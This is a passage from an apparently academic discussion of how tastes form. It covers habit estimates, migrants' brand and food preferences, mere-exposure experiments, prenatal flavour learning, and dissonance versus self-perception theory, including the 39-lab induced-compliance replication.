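Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of the strength of habit formation from 81 studies and found an average of 0.4. Estimates averaged 0.6 in studies of whole economies but only 0.1 in studies of households. The difference was still 0.5 after they controlled for 30 features of the studies. Havranek and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in an earlier version of the paper covering 567 estimates, so selective publication is not an obvious explanation.

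A gap this large should make us doubt that both kinds of study are measuring the same thing. National consumption may change slowly for reasons other than taste. For example, a family that has signed a lease cannot quickly cut its spending on housing, and many such families can make national consumption look habitual. Household surveys have the opposite problem, because errors in recorded spending make it look more erratic than it is and can hide a habit. We put more weight on the household figure as evidence about preferences, since it comes from the people supposed to have the habit, but it is probably too low.

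Neither figure is evidence for or against path dependence. In a linear model with *γ* below 1, habits fade by assumption, so estimating *γ* can only show how quickly they fade. Weak habit in total spending also doesn't rule out strong habits for particular goods, since a family could easily adjust its total spending and still refuse to switch to a different coffee.

### Brands that move house with their buyers

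To test whether past consumption shapes present tastes, researchers need to compare people with different histories who face the same shops and prices, such as migrants and longtime residents of the same area. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined the purchase records of about 38,000 American households with a survey of where their members had lived. They studied packaged goods such as coffee and mayonnaise, whose leading brands often differ by region.

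When people moved to another state, about 60% of the gap between buying patterns in their old and new states closed at once. Half of the remaining gap was still there 20 years later. If a brand has 70% of the market in one state and 30% in another, people who move from the first to the second would give it about 46% of their purchases on arrival and about 38% two decades later.

The immediate drop shows how much depends on current prices, advertising and what the shops stock. The slower change is harder to explain without some effect of past experience. Skill seems an unlikely explanation, since using a different mayonnaise takes little training. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences account for 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

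The migrants' purchases keep moving towards those of their new neighbours, so the differences between individual buyers fade slowly rather than last. This slow adjustment can still matter a great deal to firms. In the team's simulations, brand preferences created large barriers to entry and let early entrants keep their lead for a long time. A rival has to survive for decades while its customers' habits catch up, which is longer than most investors would wait.

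### Rice, wheat and trade in India

Food habits can form over generations. Logan and Rhode (2008), in *Moveable Feasts*, argue that what we call tastes may be left over from sensible choices people made long ago, and they use old relative prices to explain present demand. Atkin (2013), in *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India*, builds a similar idea into a model of trade. In the model, children come to prefer the foods they grow up eating, and parents mostly buy what is cheap, so each region develops a taste for the crops that grow well there.

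Habitual preferences for local staples make trade between regions less helpful for nutrition than standard models predict. If rice costs 1 rupee a unit and wheat costs 2 in a rice-growing region, and trade brings both prices to 1.5, a household that eats 10 units of each still pays 30 rupees. But a household that grew up on rice and eats 20 units of rice and 5 of wheat now pays 37.5 rupees instead of 30. The same thing happens in a wheat-growing region with the grains reversed. In both regions, the favourite grain becomes more expensive, although farmers who sell it also earn more.

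Atkin tests the model's predictions on household surveys from many Indian regions, measuring taste as the part of a food's budget share that prices and total food spending don't explain. This measure has the same weakness as Adams and colleagues' measure of the taste for tobacco, and migrants provide a better test.

### The calories that migrants give up

During the Bengal famine of 1943, in which between 1.5 and 4 million people died, the authorities sent large supplies of wheat and millet to a population used to rice. Investigators later reported that few people could be persuaded to eat them at home, and that wheat was spoiling in the stores. People may have preferred rice that strongly, but perhaps they didn't know how to cook the alternatives.

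In *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, Atkin (2016) tries to separate these explanations using Indian surveys from 1983 and 1987–88, which cover 240,040 households and 169 foods. The surveys sampled neighbours in groups of ten, so Atkin could compare migrants with locals who faced very similar prices. About 6% of the households included a husband or wife who had moved from another state. At the time, 64% of all households consumed fewer calories than the official norms for an adequate diet.

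For the same spending on food, migrant households consumed 1.6% fewer calories per person than similar neighbours. The gap appeared only among migrants whose tastes were poorly suited to local prices, meaning that the typical diet of their home state gave fewer calories per rupee than the local diet. It was largest, at 7.2%, where both husband and wife had moved to such a place. At the sample's average intake, that is about 160 calories per person a day. Among undernourished households in the same position, the gap was still 5.3%.

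Atkin found that the gap did not close as migrants had time to learn, and that it was not small in families where one spouse was local. This is evidence that migrants did not merely lack information or recipes. The gap was also larger when only the husband was a migrant than when only the wife was. Women usually bought and cooked the food, so ignorance of local cooking should have had the opposite effect. This suggests that local wives were cooking what their husbands liked.

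This study is better evidence against the skill explanation than the tobacco or cigarette data. It is not conclusive, because Stigler and Becker could still say that the husband had built up an ability to enjoy his home cuisine, which his wife's cooking could not supply. The study also doesn't show that past eating produced every preference it measures, since families may follow religious food rules for reasons other than habit.

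The main question for path dependence is whether the gap ever closes. In the 2016 study, 41% of the migrant households had moved at least 20 years before, so migrants' tastes last for much of a lifetime. But Atkin reports in an earlier version of his paper on trade that the shortfall in calories disappears two generations after migration, as tastes adjust to local prices. This looks like the fading habit, with each generation as one period.

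The strongest hint of lasting divergence comes from comparing whole states. An earlier version of *The Caloric Costs of Culture* notes that the relative price of rice and wheat was similar in Kerala and Punjab, yet people in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat and people in Punjab ate ten times as much wheat as rice. A reinforcing habit would produce this pattern, but so would a fading habit if prices had once been very different and tastes were still adjusting. We cannot distinguish the two from a comparison at one point in time.

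Longer records suggest that diets change slowly. Atkin cites work by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian showing that the Old World adopted crops from the Americas over hundreds of years. *Nutrition Transition and Changing Food Preferences in India* (Law, Fraser and Piracha, 2019) finds that cereals have become less important in Indian diets, partly because preferences have changed. If that shift has narrowed the difference between diets in Kerala and Punjab at similar prices, the difference was not permanent. Comparing the two states' diets in later surveys would be a simple way to check.

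## Repeated exposure and acquired tastes in food

Habit models assume that eating a food strengthens the taste for it, but they don't explain how. One possible explanation is the mere-exposure effect, in which repeated encounters with something make people like it more, without any reward or new information. Zajonc stated the modern hypothesis in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), where "mere" exposure means only that a person is able to perceive the thing.

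In everyday life, repeated exposure to a food usually comes with other experiences that could explain why someone grows to like it. A child who eats olives at parties may come to like them because she enjoys the parties. This is reward learning, in which liking spreads to the olives from something she already liked. She may also have expected olives to make her ill and learned that they are safe. Or she may have felt uneasy about a strange food, whatever she believed about it, until the unease wore off. Experimenters can exclude reward learning by using stimuli that bring no reward. Reduced fear is harder to exclude, and Zajonc himself thought that exposure increases liking by reducing fear. The term "mere-exposure effect" refers to the increase in liking after repeated exposure, without specifying the mechanism.

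### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc began with correlations. He asked students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, and in 82% of pairs the favoured word was also the more common in print. High-school students in the American Midwest gave higher ratings to fruits and vegetables with common names, from 5.13 out of 6 for apples to 2.38 for mangoes. For seven vegetables with known farm output, the ranking by output almost matched the ranking by liking (a correlation of 0.96). Because farmers may simply grow what people like, Zajonc turned to experiments.

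In the first experiment, 72 people practised pronouncing invented "Turkish" words. Each person saw two words once, two twice, two five times, two ten times and two 25 times, for about two seconds each time. The experimenter then said that the words were adjectives and asked people to guess how good or bad the meaning of each one was, on a scale from 0 to 6. They also rated two words they had never seen. Across the group, every word appeared equally often at every frequency, so how pleasant a word sounded could not distort the result.

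Practice might have made the words easier to say, so the second experiment used Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. In the third, people looked at yearbook photographs of men and said how much they might like each man.

| Material | Average rating, never seen | Average rating, seen 25 times | Items rated higher when seen 5 to 25 times than 0 to 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
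| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Since 3 was the neutral point, ratings went from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable. They rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling, whether from one to two or from ten to 20, added about the same amount. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect from repeating ordinary English words. A few more exposures make little difference to someone who has already seen a word a thousand times.

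A fourth experiment measured 14 people's skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Their response to a word shrank over its first seven or eight appearances and then levelled off. Words that had appeared only once or twice still produced a large response late in the session, so people were not just getting used to the laboratory. Zajonc saw the shrinking response as a sign that new things provoke a mild fear, which fades when nothing bad happens.

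The first two experiments are weaker evidence about preferences than they seem, because people were guessing at meanings. Zajonc's word counts show that favourable words tend to be common, so someone familiar with this pattern could reasonably guess that the frequent words meant something good without liking them more. The experiment with photographs largely avoids this problem, but its results were the least consistent.

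### How large the effect is, and where it fails

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which implies that exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Bornstein found a moderate effect when people saw a mixture of items but no significant effect when they saw only one, as Mrkva and Van Boven note in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (2020).

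In 2017, Matthew Montoya and colleagues estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose with exposure and then fell, in an inverted U. If liking after *n* exposures changes by

*bn* − *cn*²

with *b* and *c* both positive, it peaks at *b*/2*c* exposures and declines after that. The team found this shape for pictures and other visual material, but not for sounds. Zajonc's data could not have ruled it out, because he stopped at 25 exposures and a logarithmic curve looks much like the first half of an inverted U.

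Some experiments have found no effect of repeated exposure. In *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, Young (2022) describes four by Jason Chow and colleagues, published in *Psychology and Aging*. Each tested 50 younger and 50 older adults, who saw 24 faces varying numbers of times and later rated these and 24 new ones. All four gave substantial evidence against an effect of repetition. The ratings did detect a preference for younger faces in both age groups, so a faulty procedure seems unlikely. Chow's team suggests that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a photograph, or that the effect may have shrunk as evidence has built up, as has happened with other findings in psychology and medicine.

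Repetition may well increase liking for some things, but the laboratory evidence that it does so for faces is now poor, and later results are no more encouraging. *Gaze cues (repeatedly) fail to influence person evaluation*, from 2025, reports an experiment in which 31 people rated faces over ten exposures. The data were about 14 times more probable if exposure made no difference than if it did. However, participants rated the faces at every exposure, and *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that ratings tend to fall with repetition in studies of this kind, whereas studies that find a rise usually collect ratings after the exposures are over. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, people who had just meditated preferred faces they had seen before (about 4.6 against 4.3), while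 a control group showed no preference.

### Four explanations and their difficulties

Zajonc's explanation, the loss of wariness, fits the skin measurements. It doesn't easily explain the inverted U, since liking should level off rather than fall once the fear has gone, or why liking depends on what else people see. Mrkva and Van Boven showed people items nine times each, alongside others that appeared either more or less often. People liked the items more when the others appeared less often, and the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. Older experiments with Chinese characters suggest the same. On a scale from −3 to 3, characters shown nine times scored 0.77 when the others appeared three times and −0.02 when some appeared 243 times, although these scores come from separate experiments.

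Other theories explain the effect of exposure by fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something familiar. In one version, ease is itself pleasant. *The face of illusory truth* (2025) provides some evidence for this. When people encountered a statement again, the muscle that draws the brows together relaxed, a sign of more positive feeling and less effort. These signs weakened as the gap between repetitions grew. In another version, people notice the ease and mistake it for liking. If so, they should make this mistake less often when they remember the repetitions, because they can attribute the ease to those instead.

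In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues ran three online experiments in which 3,623 volunteers saw invented words or unfamiliar brands up to 12 times. The researchers then inferred liking indirectly from three tasks, for instance from how quickly people sorted a word together with pleasant ones. Exposure affected the results of two of the three tasks, and the effect was more robust among people who accurately remembered how often each item had appeared.

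That result fits a third explanation, in which people infer from an item's frequency that it is probably safe or good. In earlier experiments by the same group, just telling people that an item would appear often changed how they evaluated it. This explanation is weakest for exposures that people cannot remember and for infants, who are unlikely to reason about frequency in this way.

Mrkva and Van Boven's own explanation is salience. Repeated items stand out, and people both like what stands out and judge it more extremely. This explains why the other items matter, and why there is evidence that exposure helps neutral and pleasant things more than unpleasant ones. But Zajonc's items started just below neutral, so more extreme judgments alone would have lowered their ratings. Under the salience theory, their rise depends on the separate claim that people like what stands out. Mrkva and Van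 Boven say only that salience explains part of the effect, which seems right, since each of the other explanations also has some evidence.

### Liking what one cannot recognise

If repeated exposure increases liking through conscious reasoning, it should have no effect when people don't know what they have seen. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, tested this with irregular eight-sided shapes. They showed 24 people ten shapes each, flashing every shape five times in dim light for a thousandth of a second at a time. They then showed each old shape beside a new one for one second, and asked which the person liked better and which had appeared before.

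People recognised the old shape 48% of the time, about what guessing would produce, but said they liked it better 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 participants preferred the old shapes overall, while only five recognised them at better than chance. The preference appeared only when people felt at least half sure of it. When they said they were guessing about which shape they liked, they chose the old one 48% of the time.

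Bornstein's meta-analysis later suggested that exposures outside awareness have larger effects than noticed ones. But Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no increase in liking for items that people did not recognise. Van Dessel and colleagues re-examined three papers reporting that unnoticed exposures affect indirect measures of liking, and judged the evidence weak for all but one of the results. The 1980 study was small and later findings have been mixed, so the evidence for an effect without awareness is weak. Larger recent experiments suggest that memory strengthens the effect.

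### Flavours before birth

People are born with some of their likes. Infants like sweet tastes and tend to reject bitter and sour ones, and a liking for salt appears by about four or five months. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* adds umami, the savoury taste found in many protein-rich foods, to the inborn likes. These tendencies probably helped our ancestors find energy and avoid poisons. But they leave many food preferences undecided, because much of the difference between foods such as carrot and garlic is in their smell.

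Learning about such flavours starts early, since some of what a pregnant woman eats flavours the fluid around the fetus, and later her milk. In a trial published in 2001, Julie Mennella and colleagues randomly assigned women to drink carrot juice late in pregnancy, to drink it while breastfeeding, or to drink only water. When the infants tried carrot-flavoured cereal at around six months, those already exposed to the flavour showed less dislike of it. Random assignment matters because mothers who choose to eat carrots in pregnancy probably go on serving them. The pregnancy group is also about as close as food research gets to mere exposure, whereas infants who learn a flavour from milk may be learning from reward, since milk brings energy and comfort.

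*Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, a meta-analysis of studies on carrot, garlic, anise and other flavours, found that exposure to flavours before birth affects children's reactions to them in the first year, though not on every measure. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026) looked for longer effects in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*. Women took capsules of powdered kale or carrot on at least four days a week from 36 weeks of pregnancy until birth. At age three, their children made fewer negative faces at the smell they had been exposed to in the womb than at the other one. But only 12 of the original 34 children took part at that age. The test also used a smell on a cotton bud, so we don't know whether the children would have eaten more kale.

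The timing of exposure may also matter. *You Are What You (First) Eat* describes a later trial by Mennella's group using a formula made from broken-down milk protein, which most people find unpleasant. The trial found a sensitive period before four months of age, when exposure largely determines whether an infant finds the flavour pleasant.

### Repeated tasting

In 1982, Leann Birch and Diane Marlin gave two-year-olds unfamiliar cheeses or fruits between two and 20 times over several weeks. The more often the children had tasted a food, the more they tended to choose it afterwards.

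Results in preschools are less consistent. *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes an eight-month American programme that put unfamiliar or unpopular fruit and vegetables on the menu twice a week. Compared with children at another centre, those in the programme became more willing to try three of nine foods (turnip, swede and beetroot), but liked none of them better. In a British study in the same review, children who had mooli, a white radish, as a weekly snack for ten weeks ate more of it, and still did at 36 weeks. Children in these studies often eat together, so they may also be copying one another.

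*Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* reviewed 13 articles on repeated exposure, most of which reported some success, though it did not always last. Exposure alone failed with raw broccoli. Children ate more of it only when it came with a familiar sauce, which suggests reward learning. Too much repetition may also reduce liking. In *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program*, preschool classes did 16 activities with the same four vegetables over ten months. The children came to like the vegetables less, and their teachers said they seemed tired of them. This looks like the falling part of an inverted U, in which liking rises with exposure and then declines, although the children already knew these vegetables before the program.

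In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026) had 70 Danish adults who were unfamiliar with fava beans eat them 12 times in three weeks. One group ate them plain, another added a barbecue spice they already liked, and a third added oil for extra energy. Everyone rated plain fava beans on a nine-point scale before and after the three weeks. Liking rose from 5.09 to 6.41 in the plain group and fell slightly in the other two. Liking for butter beans, which nobody ate between the two ratings, did not change significantly in any group.

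If people had only learned that fava beans are harmless, ratings should have risen in all three groups, since they all ate the same number of servings. But the plain group had been eating the exact dish used in the test, and plain beans may have seemed dull to people used to spice or oil. The researchers did not assign people fully at random or include a group that ate no beans. Five of the 27 people in the plain group dropped out, and nobody left the other groups. If those five had stayed and shown no change, the average rise would have been about 1.1 points instead of 1.3, so the dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole result.

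### A new preference or less doubt

A person's rating of a food can rise without any change in her preferences. Suppose she would rate an unfamiliar bean 6 if it tasted pleasant and 0 if it tasted horrible, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it tastes horrible. Before she tries it, her expected rating is 4.8. If she then finds it pleasant, her rating rises to 6 only because she now knows how it tastes.

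But if her expectations are accurate, one strange food in five will turn out horrible and drop from 4.8 to 0, so her average rating across many foods will stay at 4.8. Learning raises average ratings only if people begin too pessimistic or dislike uncertainty itself. Both are plausible for toddlers trying turnip, and the preschool children who became willing to try new vegetables without liking them more may only have become less uncertain about them.

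This explanation is less plausible for the Danish adults, who gave their first rating after a bite of the beans and so already knew roughly how the beans tasted. More information doesn't reliably increase liking in other settings either. In the replications reported in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, people expected to like a person more if they knew more about them, but their actual liking did not rise steadily with the number of traits they learned.

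If the effect of unnoticed exposures were reliable, it would be good evidence against conscious learning. It could not rule out learning altogether, since an animal can come to treat something as safe without reasoning about it. A 60% preference among meaningless shapes may show only what sways a choice when a person has no settled ranking.

Repeated exposure might also increase liking by building skill. If people like familiar things because they process them more easily, Stigler and Becker could call that ease a form of consumption capital and say that tastes have stayed the same. Experiments that measure only exposure and liking cannot distinguish this explanation from a change in tastes.

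### Coming to like the burn

Most people dislike the burn of chilli at first, but regular eaters know what it feels like and seek it out. This is harder to explain if exposure only removes doubt. Reduced sensitivity does not explain most of this liking. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller, who studied chilli eaters in Mexico and the United States, concluded in 1980 that people come to enjoy the burn itself.

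The preference therefore seems to have changed, but perhaps not because of mere exposure. People nearly always eat chilli in food, often with family, and it makes bland meals more interesting. The food, the company and the added interest could each act as a reward. Reward could also explain the result of the British experiment with spiced dishes, where every exposure was a meal.

Rozin and Schiller also suggested that the early unpleasantness might be necessary. People may come to enjoy the burn as they enjoy a roller coaster, once they realise they are in no danger. Learning that chilli is harmless would then be only part of the process, because that knowledge alone gives people no reason to want more. Another suggestion was that the pain releases the body's own opiates. If either idea is right, people learn to like chilli in a different way from carrot or fava beans, which don't hurt.

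## Inferring one's own attitudes from one's behaviour

In 1967 the social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn about their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do. His example was a man who, when asked if he likes brown bread, replies that he must, because he is always eating it. The man's wife could have given the same answer from the same evidence.

Bem set out self-perception theory in full in 1972. It holds that people infer their attitudes partly from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, and that they rely on this most when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous. A man who gags at the smell of brown bread, for example, doesn't need to infer his dislike from what he buys. The circumstances matter because payment or pressure can explain an action without any attitude behind it. Similarly, a hospital patient who eats brown bread learns little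 about his tastes if the ward serves nothing else.

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger had already given a different reason why attitudes follow behaviour. As Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Dissonance*, two thoughts are dissonant when they bear on each other and one suggests the opposite of the other, like "I care about animals" and "I eat meat". People try to relieve the discomfort this causes, often by changing an attitude, since they can't undo what they have done.

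Festinger's theory requires someone who holds an attitude, acts against it and feels bad, whereas Bem's requires neither the bad feeling nor a prior attitude. Behaviour can replace one preference with another if Festinger is right, but if Bem is right, it may only give people a view on something they had never thought much about, or reveal to them a preference they already had.

### One dollar or twenty

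Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students spend an hour on dull tasks, loading spools onto a tray and then turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 and others $20 (more than $200 today) to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant, who was really a confederate, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group was not asked to do this. An interviewer later asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5.

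Bem then described the experiment to 75 other students, each of whom heard about one participant and guessed his rating.

| Participant | His own average rating | Observers' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Lied for $1 | 1.35 | 0.52 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The larger payment produced less change, which surprised psychologists who thought that rewards strengthen whatever they follow. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie, so the well-paid students had little dissonance to relieve. Students who had lied for $1 lacked that excuse and relieved their dissonance by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. Bem argued that a man who hears himself praise a task for $20 attributes the praise to the money, while a man who does so for $1 concludes that he probably meant it. Observers who had told no lie, and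 so had no dissonance to relieve, reproduced the pattern.

Russell Jones and colleagues objected in 1968 that Bem's observers, unlike the participant, did not know how bored he had been before he lied. Bem and Keith McConnell replied in 1970 with an experiment in which people who had just written an essay against their own views tended to misremember their earlier attitude as matching their new one. If people forget their old attitudes that easily, they may be in much the same position as an observer. But reducing dissonance could equally cause the forgetting.

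### Looking for the discomfort

Since both theories predicted the same ratings, researchers tested whether the change depended on discomfort. By then they mostly varied choice instead of pay. In this method, called induced compliance, experimenters get people to argue for something they oppose, and either stress that they are free to refuse or just tell them to do it.

In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless pill before asking them to write in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would have no effect. Among students who expected no effect, those given a free choice about writing the essay were afterwards more favourable to the ban (9.1 on a 31-point scale) than those given none (4.5). The difference disappeared among students who expected to feel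 tense (3.4 against 3.5), presumably because they blamed their discomfort on the pill. It grew among those who expected to feel relaxed (13.4 against 4.7). Self-perception theory does not obviously explain these results, since a pill's effect on someone's nerves is irrelevant to what she can infer about her opinions from her essay.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested in 1977 that dissonance explains attitude change after people act against their attitudes, and self-perception explains it after people go a little further than their attitudes would have taken them. They first asked students which political positions they found acceptable. Some students then wrote in support of a position more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, and others wrote in support of one they rejected. In both groups, students who were free to choose whether to write shifted their attitudes towards the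 position they had supported. Telling students that the small booth they were sitting in might make them tense removed this shift among those arguing for a position they rejected, but made no difference among those arguing for an acceptable one.

The evidence for this elegant settlement comes from very few people. Zanna and Cooper had ten students in each group, and Fazio and colleagues had eight. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 studies that used essays of this kind. Outside their own project, the median study had 13.5 people per group and the largest had 70. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate an effect, and if researchers leave the failures unpublished, the literature will look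 much stronger than it is.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people per group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Outside experts approved the new design and analysis plan before any data were collected.

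Most of the students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. Two groups then had about five minutes to write arguments in favour of it, supposedly for the committee that would decide. The experimenter told the high-choice group that writing was "completely voluntary", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The experimenter told the low-choice group to begin. A third group, also with a free choice, suggested other issues for the university to look into. Thirty-seven of the laboratories had already asked students about fees, usually about two weeks earlier.

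| Group | Change in attitude since first survey | Attitude afterwards (1 = strongly against, 9 = strongly for) | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the rise, high choice | 1.00 | 2.60 | 6.50 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the rise, low choice | 0.97 | 2.66 | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 0.47 | 2.14 | 6.91 | 1.89 |

Choice had no significant effect on attitude change. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11, whereas earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance had found effects of 0.51 and 0.81. The result was the same when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had ignored the instructions, and the effects did not vary significantly between laboratories.

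Arguing for the rise moved attitudes more than writing the neutral essay did, by a modest 0.31 standard deviations. The neutral group also became less hostile to the rise, so the arguments can account for only about half of the one-point shift. Students who had argued for higher fees were still firmly against them. Bowles's test for a changed preference requires the change to last, but the researchers asked within minutes, so nobody knows whether it did.

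### What this does to each theory

The replication most damages versions of dissonance theory that treat free choice as essential. Psychologists developed them over several decades, partly to distinguish dissonance from its rivals. Festinger's original theory, which requires only inconsistency, fits the results better. Students who argued for the rise felt more conflicted and somewhat more uncomfortable than the neutral group, whether or not they had a free choice. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the essay's effect tends to support the core of the theory.

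But there is little sign that the discomfort caused the change in attitude. In the high-choice group, the students who felt worst about arguing for higher fees were the least favourable to them afterwards. Adjusting for discomfort widened the gap between this group and the neutral one, when it should have narrowed the gap if discomfort had driven the change. Changing an attitude may relieve the discomfort, however, so those who changed most would feel best by the time they were asked. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, predicted this pattern for much the same reason. A simpler explanation is that students who strongly opposed higher fees both disliked arguing for them and were hard to persuade.

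Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort counts against self-perception theory. This conclusion seems hasty, because Bem's theory neither requires nor rules out discomfort. The bigger problem for the theory is that choice had no detectable effect. If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour as an observer would, they should draw weaker conclusions from an essay they were ordered to write than from one they agreed to write. Bem could answer that these students already knew what they thought about fees, having averaged about 1.6 out of 9 in the first survey, so they had no need to infer it. That would reconcile the theory with the null result, but would leave it unable to explain why the essays had any effect.

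The simplest explanation may be that the students persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may come up with one she finds convincing, whether or not she had a choice. The neutral group wrote nothing about fees, so the experiment cannot separate this explanation from Festinger's. To separate them, researchers could have another group list the same arguments purely as an exercise, with no committee waiting to act on them. If self-persuasion fully explains the result, the students' beliefs about fees changed, but their underlying preferences may not have.

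### The dispute over choice

Defenders of dissonance theory replied that the low-choice group had too much choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in this group rated their freedom to decline close to the midpoint of the scale on average, so they may also have felt responsible for what they wrote. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data, comparing students by how free they said they felt instead of by group. Students who argued for the rise brought their attitudes into line with their essays only if they reported a lot of freedom. Pauer and colleagues conclude that the feeling of choice is crucial after all, and that the usual way of manipulating it may no longer work.

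In their reply, Sleegers and colleagues accept that the low-choice group felt freer than usual, but they found that researchers had reported support for dissonance theory in nine earlier studies where low-choice groups felt even freer. They also warn that Pauer's result is a correlation. Students with strong views on fees may have felt less free while writing and changed their attitudes less, without one causing the other. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory does not explain.

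The experiment offers a further check on Pauer's interpretation. Stressing choice raised students' sense of freedom by about two points out of nine, but the high-choice group did not change their attitudes more, as they should have if feeling freer steadily increased attitude change. The Harmon-Joneses' objection still holds if a moderate sense of freedom is enough to produce the full dissonance effect. Testing that would require a group with very little sense of choice, which is hard to arrange now that ethics rules require researchers to tell participants that they can leave.

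In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Eddie Harmon-Jones argues that the 1983 article was an odd choice to replicate because only one of its two experiments found the attitude change. He also cites a 2025 study in which the language model GPT-4o expressed attitudes closer to an essay it had just written, especially when the prompt offered it a choice, and suggests that it picked up the tendency from people. This is very indirect evidence compared with an experiment on almost 5,000 people. He is right that induced compliance is only one of many ways to study dissonance. Research on how people come to like what they have chosen, for instance, uses quite different methods. Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not refuted the theory.

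### Rewards and later interest

Self-perception theory also predicts that when people start being paid for something they already enjoy doing, they may put their behaviour down to the payment and conclude that they don't enjoy it that much.

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this on 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out again during free play, with no reward on offer. Children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got it as a surprise. The certificate itself did no harm, because a child who didn't expect it could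 not have started drawing to get it, and so had no reason to doubt that she wanted to draw.

Two groups of researchers pooled the many experiments that followed and argued about them for years. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce analysed 96 studies and found no general harm from rewards, only a small negative effect when people expected a tangible reward just for taking part. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 128 studies and found more harm. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28, while praise increased that time by 0.33. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 that rewards can increase interest in tasks people initially find dull.

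The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Both find that an expected, tangible reward for merely doing something enjoyable tends to reduce later interest, and that praise tends to increase it. Paying children to eat a vegetable they hate probably carries little risk, because they have little interest in it to lose.

It is less clear that self-inference is the reason. If people conclude that they like an activity less, they should say so when asked, but in Deci's analysis rewards for taking part reduced reported interest by only 0.15 standard deviations. The children in the original experiment may also have been too young for this kind of reasoning. In 1976 Rachel Karniol and Michael Ross found that many children of about that age assume someone offered a reward for playing with a toy likes the toy more. Deci and Ryan instead argue that people who work for a reward feel controlled,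 which they dislike whatever they infer about their tastes.

### Self-signalling

Economists have turned self-perception into a model of choice in which people learn about themselves from their actions and sometimes choose an action because of what they will learn from it. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec wrote in 2003 that an action can have "diagnostic" value, from what it reveals about the person's own character, as well as the ordinary value of its results. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole call this self-signalling and explain that it works because people remember what they did better than why they did it. A woman may remember giving to charity last year but not whether she gave out of kindness, out of guilt or because a friend was watching.

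Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is generous or selfish, and that generous people give with probability 0.8 and selfish people with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, if she remembers giving, the probability that she is generous is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

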